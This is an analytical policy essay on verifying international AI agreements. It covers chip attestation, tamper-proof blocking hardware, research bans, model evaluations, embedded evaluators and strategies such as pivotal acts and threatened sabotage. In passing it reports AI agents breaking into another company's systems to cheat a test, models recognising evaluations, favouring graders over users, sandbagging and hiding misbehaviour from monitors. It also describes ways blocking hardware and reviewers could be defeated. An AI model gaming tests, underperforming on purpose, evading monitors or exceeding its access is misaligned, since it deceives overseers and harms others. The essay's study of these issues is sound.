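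Harack and colleagues describe two ways to build the verification system, one using the attestation features in existing chips and the other recording network traffic. Both need a neutral data center to check the records, and states could use both at once so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system. Harack and colleagues think that equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take years. They expect major investments but leave the cost of recording traffic at scale as an open question. Eleven months later, Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built a device, though their small research team was not the kind of focused effort the estimate assumed.

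### Chips that block forbidden work

Most of these methods only detect violations. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could also prevent them. A guarantee processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. It can count operations and sign a record of them, or stop a computation that breaks a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

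Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, suggest ways for rivals to trust the same device. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make the enclosures hard to open.

Under an agreement based on automatic rules, all the major governments would sign each update to the rules, and each update would expire after, for example, three months. A chip without a current update would lock. This would stop a country from keeping old rules, but a government that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and lock everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some of the governments extend the existing rules without the others.

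The rules are hard to write. A program would have to decide from technical information alone whether a computation was dangerous, and the danger often depends on what people do with the results. A limit on the number of operations is much easier to program than a ban on malicious use. Ansari says flexHEGs still need research, and cites an estimate that strong physical security could take several years. States that import chips may also refuse to let foreign governments decide what those chips can run.

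### If a breakout could be decisive within hours

Aarne and Petrie generally expect reporting to make agreements more stable than blocking does, because if a country defeats the blocking on its own chips, its rivals remain restricted until they can unblock theirs. They make an exception for a breakout that could become decisive within hours, because a report might arrive too late, but they do not consider such a breakout particularly plausible at present.

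Their model makes it possible to test that exception. It gives each country a payoff of 1 for keeping the agreement, *U* for winning a race, and 0 for losing or for a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in a race and *W* is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, the agreement is stable when

*U*(1 − *p*)*W* < 1.

With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, *W* has to stay below 74 percent for reporting alone to deter a breakout. Quick detection might keep *W* near 50 percent. If a few hours of cheating guaranteed victory, *W* would be 100 percent and a breakout would be worth 1.35. Reporting alone could then deter a breakout only if both countries put the chance of catastrophe above one third.

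Now suppose that the chips block forbidden work, and a government has a probability *c* of secretly defeating the block. If nobody notices a failed attempt, the government still has the agreement, worth 1, so trying is attractive however small *c* is. If its rival does notice and a race begins at even odds, failure is worth only 0.675, and trying is worthwhile only if *c* is above 48 percent. In this extension of the model, blocking can therefore stabilize an agreement against a very fast breakout only if the other side can detect tampering, so the parties would still need inspections.

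A country attempting a breakout within hours would more likely use a model it already had, perhaps for a cyberattack, than train a new one, since even a million H100s would need about two weeks for a frontier training run. The chips would therefore have to block certain uses of models as well as training. One solution is to allow only approved work. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which governments ban all large computations after a serious incident and gradually add exceptions. A list of approved work would be easier to program than a general definition of danger, but armies would have to seek their rivals' approval for the models they wanted to run.

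Blocking is also easier to defeat when it is meant to prevent the use of a model rather than its training. A government would have to free a large number of chips from the block to train a model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie note that it might have to break into only one device to take a finished model out of the system. It could then run the model on any chips that lacked the block.

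## Can research and trained models be checked?

Chip counts and workload checks protect an agreement only while dangerous AI takes a lot of computation, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. A government that accepts a limit today has to worry about what its rival will be able to do below that limit in a few years.

### How fast a compute limit wears out

If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a result that takes *F* operations today will take *F*/*g*^(*t*) operations after *t* years. For a result that takes 10^25 operations now, the figures are:

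| Time from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need ten months to get this result today. Two years from now, it would need about five weeks at the slower rate of improvement and eight days at the faster one. After five years at the faster rate, eight of the chips could do it in five days. The parties could lower the limit every year, but each time it would apply to more ordinary computing and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

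In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. An average rate may therefore be wrong for a small hidden site.

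Progress may also have sped up since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI systems helping with the research. One company's benchmark scores can't be converted into an efficiency rate, but a rule that only held training compute to its earlier growth would not have prevented this acceleration.

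### Restricting the research itself

An agreement could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher, who works at MIRI, asks how governments could verify such a restriction and leaves open exactly which research they should ban.

Small experiments are practically impossible to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent models from 2024, with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would make owners declare only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory could do such work without declaring anything. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers who want to advance the frontier eventually have to test their ideas on a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find.

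Researchers are easier to count than experiments. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter, although the number could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold annual improvement would become one of about 12 percent, and reducing the required computation tenfold would take 21 years instead of two. Progress would probably slow less than this, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas, and Scher calls his own figure speculative.

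AI systems that do research could undo much of this benefit. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, and any of the experts might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a capable model. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this shift has begun, although people still direct the research there.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban, grouped into four categories by what they target. Five of them, such as public statements by leaders, would give a rival more confidence but are not verification in the usual sense.

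| Target | Number | Highest priority in the group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Somebody has to know and be willing to talk |
| Declared companies and laboratories | 12 | AI systems that review code | Inspectors have to know they have all the code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Hidden chips escape the review |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably show what a model cannot do |

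Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. As one precedent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments might also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

He prefers automated checks for declared organizations. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also review large training runs for undisclosed methods. A secret project might develop such a method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it then used the method on a large declared cluster.

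These priorities are informal judgments of cost and benefit, not test results, and automated review in particular depends on a reviewer that is hard to fool. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." OpenAI had invited that investigation, whereas a company breaking a treaty could write its code to mislead the reviewer.

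The more thorough mechanisms would also be very intrusive. Inspectors might oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices and require researchers to work in secure rooms without phones. Automated classifiers would have to read users' questions and AI models' answers to catch models doing forbidden research. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that sensitive information could leak. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk.

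### What a certified test would require

Inspectors could also test trained models. If an agreement froze both compute and research, an unexplained jump in ability would suggest cheating. This works only for models inspectors can access, so it would not expose a project that kept its model secret.

A rival would first have to know that the tested model was the one in use. The Prover could commit to a hash of the weights before the test, and inspectors could later rerun a sample of the answers the model gave in use to check that the same weights had produced them. But the same weights can do more with better tools or more attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. So a rule about ability would have to specify the tools and the number of attempts as well as the score.

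The testers would also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which engineers call elicitation. If the agreement sets a ceiling on ability, the Prover benefits from a low score and might train the model to do badly. Inspectors would need permission to train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appeared. Even then, Scher writes, it is not currently feasible to put an upper bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the right method to elicit it.

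During the test, the Prover would want to keep its weights secret, and the Verifier its questions, because a Prover who knew the questions could train the model to fail only those. In one possible arrangement, the Prover would load the weights into a neutral facility, the Verifier would load the questions, and only the score would come out. Both would have to trust the facility's chips, which raises the same difficulties as recomputing a rival's training records.

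### Checking a narrow property is not certifying safety

Even a perfectly run test supports only a limited claim. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a particular kind of failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of that kind. If the developer gives it a million such tasks a day, the model could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily.

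The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings tested. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said in the same report that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of many interacting agents.

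An agreement to hold back might require verifying only narrow claims. Scher gives the example of a rule requiring that code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data and that the model score below some threshold on AI research tasks. Inspectors could check the first part from records of the data, if researchers can develop reliable ways to prove which data a developer used. The elicitation problem complicates checking the second part. Certifying that a model is safe would be far more ambitious, because the certificate would have to cover whatever anyone might do with the model, using any tools.

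Even the narrow claims are weaker when models can recognize tests. According to Scher, the field lacks evaluation methods that stay reliable as models get better at recognizing them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behavior, describes joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior. In another of their joint studies, models came to favor the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progressed, so such a model might do well on a test because the test has a grader.

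Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors could check that reasoning for signs of deception. But the text is good evidence only if it reflects what determines the model's behavior. Training that rewards a model for pleasing a grader may also teach it to write reasoning that pleases the grader. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to find out whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls would be detectable, which suggests that the company considers the question open. In 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and its testers found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

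### What interpretability could add

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might provide evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. While a model runs, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record activations when the model recognizes a test and when it doesn't, then build a detector that distinguishes the two. Inspectors could run the detector during an evaluation and give less weight to answers the model gave when it appeared to recognize the test.

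This would still check only one narrow property, because a detector finds only what it was designed to find. It may stop working on a new model, and a Prover who knew how it worked could train a model to defeat it. To rule out such training, inspectors would need to experiment on the weights, which requires much more access than seeing a test score. The detector could then help show that a known warning sign was absent from a particular set of tests, but not that the model had no dangerous abilities.

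OpenAI currently uses outside interpretability research mainly to improve its own models. It has brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyze models during training and debug them. The "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own staff, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish findings. The work may well make the models safer, but a rival government would learn little from it about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise.

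### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside a company can see training records, unreleased models and internal decisions that a test of the finished product leaves out. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, as the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that the evaluators can follow models through training, speak to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise as Amodei.

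The companies then had to decide what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence." But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

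Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. By October 15, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

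OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
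| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models subvert controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
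| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyze models' internal workings during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, thezvi notes, and none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That last omission is the most serious for a government trying to verify a promise. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often chooses which staff the evaluators may speak to. Apollo Research can at least say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

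Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. It also reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

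Access has nevertheless produced findings that the companies might not have published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The case relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR criticized the sample size, the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's later study, which found that progress had almost doubled in speed, drew on internal data about unreleased models that outsiders could not have obtained without access. It also included informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to treat that number cautiously.

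The later study also suggests that a promise to slow down would be hard to verify. METR's interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. A company that cut its pace by a fifth, from 1.9 to about 1.5 times the old rate, would still be at the edge of that interval. Inspectors with the same data and methods might be unable to tell whether it had slowed.

### Why a foreign government would not be reassured

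METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it would be much stronger if the reader were a rival state, such as China, that wanted to rely on METR's study.

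Beijing would also have to believe that Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant and that neither organization was under pressure from Washington. Anthropic chose METR, and the arrangement is voluntary. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner has legal authority over the bank, and the public can hold the regulator accountable. A foreign government could not hold METR accountable in the same way. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator reporting on a Chinese company.

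Each government could ask to send its own evaluators. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for full-time auditors. It has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the same country that licenses the plants. Foreign evaluators would face a sharper transparency–security trade-off than chip inspectors do, because they could learn a new training method and take it home, rather than just a chip count. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Anthropic already withholds its model architecture from METR for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, and it would have far more reason to withhold it from an official of a rival state.

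Spies can also target trusted intermediaries. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organization holding several countries' research secrets would attract much more capable attackers.

Automated review could expose less information, because the software might report only whether it had found a violation. Both governments would then have to trust the AI system doing the review and be sure it had been given all the relevant code. Even if they achieved both in every declared company, the review would miss an undeclared government laboratory, where a small group could test new training methods on eight chips.

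## What can a country or company do if compliance cannot be checked?

A government that expects its inspectors to miss a small secret laboratory can still try to win the race to advanced AI and then act alone, threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to winning, or hold back on its own while it is ahead. It can also limit itself to agreements that nobody gains by breaking. None of these strategies requires a rival to admit inspectors, but they all require some knowledge of the rival.

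| Strategy | What the government or company does | What it still needs to know about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Win and act alone | Builds powerful AI first and uses it to stop everyone else | How soon any of them could catch up |
| Threaten sabotage | Attacks a project that comes close to dominance | Which projects are close, early enough to attack |
| Hold back alone | Stops or slows down while ahead | How fast the follower would close the gap |
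| Make a self-enforcing agreement | Promises only what it gains nothing by breaking | Whether rivals see the same costs and benefits |

### Winning first and acting alone

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act because one safe system would not end the danger. According to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, whoever first builds an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might have to prevent others from building unaligned ones. That could be very difficult, but an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to do it.

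A commenter on Critch's second post on the subject expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless a pivotal act or process is complete by then, and expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. On that view, a careful developer may have no lead over its rivals, and waiting for them to accept inspections would use up any lead it does have.

Critch's first post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticizes the view that one team should build aligned AGI and use it to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. Critch thinks the arguments for this view are flawed and that holding it harms institutions. Years before it acts, a company that plans to shut down its rivals can give them a reason to distrust what it says about safety and to hurry to finish first. It can also give governments a reason to seize or attack the company before it is ready. In *Pivotal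 outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts that involving more people and institutions makes coordination harder, but he thinks it may be more practical and require less extreme risks.

Yudkowsky replied that he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's alternative sounded milder only because it was vague. The commenter who worried about time pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators banned Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a norm against pivotal acts might make each careful project less dangerous while leaving the world more exposed to careless ones. The commenter welcomed work on pivotal processes and objected only to making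 pivotal acts unmentionable, because a team that turned to one at the last minute would then have a plan nobody had criticized.

An opponent in the same thread put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent. The two disagreed partly about whether AI will develop smoothly enough for many small changes to add up, and partly about how likely disaster is by default. The second disagreement matters a great deal because the default risk affects whether an act counts as pivotal. In a thread called *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant doubts that destroying the world's chip factories would leave the world better off ten years later, but would call those ten years pivotal if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within two.

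Some pivotal acts are less destructive. The commenter who defended them suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. One party would then be doing the monitoring and enforcement without the others' consent, and it could monitor them only after it had won the race.

Before that, it has to judge whether its lead is long enough. Suppose a company needs six months to make its AI safe and carry out the act, and estimates that its closest rival is seven months behind. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of three months, there is a 37 percent chance that the rival is less than six months behind. With a standard deviation of one month, the chance is 16 percent, even though the company's actual lead might be the same. The company also has to make this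 judgment about every other serious rival, including any it hasn't heard of.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have got and will recognize the critical threshold before anyone reaches superintelligence. If rivals do see that a country has a long lead, they may start a war to stop it from using that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave. That would reassure rivals only if they believed the systems in use followed those documents, so the United States would need some way to prove it.

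### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from making aggressive bids for sole control of the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage such projects before they succeed. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which relies instead on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

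Rivals would start with small covert operations and escalate, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or missile strikes. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is realistic because large data centers are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They see MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can adopt an arrangement they can verify.

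The best argument for MAIM is that it doesn't depend on goodwill. States that fear domination will be tempted to sabotage their rivals anyway, so they may be safer if they discuss in advance what would provoke an attack and keep their first attacks limited. In its minimal form, MAIM doesn't need a treaty either.

Deterrence requires good intelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways it could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until China had won the race. As evidence that such surprises happen, Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which used much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised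 senior officials in Washington.

Fear of missing a real threat makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government considers missing a real bid for dominance nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. It minimizes its expected loss by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10 percent. If its estimates were accurate, about nine in ten attacks made just above that threshold would hit harmless projects. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike first.

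Satellites cannot detect the trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because chips that run automated researchers look the same from above as chips that serve customers. A state would need spies or access to the company's systems to detect it. Arnold warns that a spy close enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal the research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers belong to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first reply is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work. The second depends on forecasts, and the states that most need to be deterred may be the ones that expect to reach superintelligence quickly.

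In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis finds a circularity in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and it might need the inspections to tell. A rival could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

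He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version and switch off equipment before an attack reaches all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where players took the roles of the United States and China, Abecassis often saw each side sabotage the other's project, after which both projects continued more slowly.

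Threatening to sabotage only a rival's AI project may not deter the rival. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so a state might as well try. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a rival to spend money on protection and might steer it toward less dangerous methods. They add that a rival that kept going would reveal its intentions, and others could then escalate. This answer relies on punishment harsher than the loss of the program, and Abecassis considers such punishment more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

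Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Outsiders could observe these more easily, since a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. But the threat would then apply to the means of developing any advanced AI, and every country would have to give up some of the benefits.

### Stopping while still ahead

A leader can also pause development unilaterally and resume before the follower catches up. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for longer than one would expect from its lead, because the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

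Let *G* be the gap in capability between the two countries, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks according to

*dG*/*dt* = −(*a* + *δG*).

If the gap is *G*₀ at the halt, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

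ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were advancing at *a* + *δG*₀, so the follower's lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives Gan's multiplier, (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. When *u* is 3.9, the multiplier is 2, so a six-month lead can allow a 12-month halt. Copying then supplies 80 percent of the follower's speed at the moment of the halt, and it contributes less as the gap closes. The follower advances at about 60 percent of its earlier speed when half the gap has closed, and at about 20 percent when it catches up.

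The 12 months depend heavily on how much the follower was copying. In the fuller version of the model, where research speeds up over time, Gan gets these results for a follower that is six months behind:

| Share of the follower's progress from copying at the halt | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12.0 months |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
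| None, with as much research capacity as the leader | 4.4 months |

The leader would see the same six-month lag in every row. To know which row applied, it would need to know how its rival does research. If it couldn't find out and wanted to be sure of restarting in time, it could halt for only about four months.

If the 12-month figure is right, stopping alone reduces the risk of a global catastrophe almost as much as an agreement of the same length in Gan's simulation. The risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone halts for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27 percent if both halt for 12 months. The main advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

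These figures depend on the assumption that once one country reaches the final level of capability, neither country's AI is dangerous any longer. Gan suggests that the winner might bring this about through "a defensive intervention", which sounds much like a pivotal act. Without that assumption, the follower continues to the final level too, and even the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. So a leader that plans to hold back also has to plan what to do about the follower afterwards.

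The leader can slow down instead of halting completely. It stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which in the simulation takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The timing of the slowdown also matters. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high reduces the danger from its own AI but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. This is because the rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and run highly capable AI with fewer precautions.

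ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated the real gap in late 2026. It put China 6 to 7 months behind the United States, or 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not draw on American companies' work. The second figure builds on work by the think tank IFP. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk's author suspects they gain a little more from cheaper second-hand training data, published ideas and theft.

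If China had never copied anything, it would need 13 to 14 months at its present pace to reach the current American level. China actually starts from a better position, so this figure suggests a rough upper limit on its catch-up time. If copying fades as Gan assumes, China would probably need longer than its present lag of 6 to 7 months, unless its own research sped up sharply. Gan's 12 months is within this range, although the estimates are too loose to confirm it. The lag is also uncertain because it is based on models' public release dates. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months to the American lead, since American companies often keep their best models private for longer.

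ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably limit its companies' compute, or their use of AI for research, and still keep some of its lead. It expects longer delays before release to reduce the lead even less, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new models to copy. But such delays would not slow development inside American companies, so they would do little to reduce the dangers of unreleased models.

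The leader can lengthen its safe pause by making copying harder. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese companies can still buy access through resellers. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can record each action even if the model's reasoning is hidden. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by the Chinese technology company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges.

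### When a company stops alone

Companies have less room to hold back than countries, because several competitors may be only weeks behind. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours (2026) explains that a company that holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals with better models. A pause could set a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. At present, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind, but a rival with thousands of automated researchers might make several months' progress in that time.

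A company will sometimes pause without a promise from its competitors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to improve security and run more tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. But these pauses were short and followed problems that the companies had found in their own systems, so they are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

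The companies' written policies are less encouraging. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Gan's rule for countries, under which a leader can stop only while it is far enough ahead. Under such a rule, no company stops when none has a large lead, even if all of them would like to.

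80,000 Hours therefore wants someone to set rules for all the companies at once. Within one country, a government can set those rules and send inspectors to check compliance. It still has to decide how much of the country's lead over other countries it is willing to lose because of the rules.

### Promises that nobody gains by breaking

The remaining option is an agreement that each side would keep even without monitoring. In the agreement game, a country is tempted to break out because an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to it and a mutual pause only 2.5. If the breakout were worth 2.5 or less, deterring it would not require monitoring. Gan's payoffs allow at least two ways to reduce its value that far.

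One possibility is that a lone breakout is more dangerous. In the original example, a country that advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk rises to 34 percent, breaking out is worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.5, and the temptation is gone. But the fear remains, because a country that pauses while its rival advances would be even worse off than before. Even if a lone breakout were as dangerous as a full race, at 40 percent, a country would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before pausing became the better choice.

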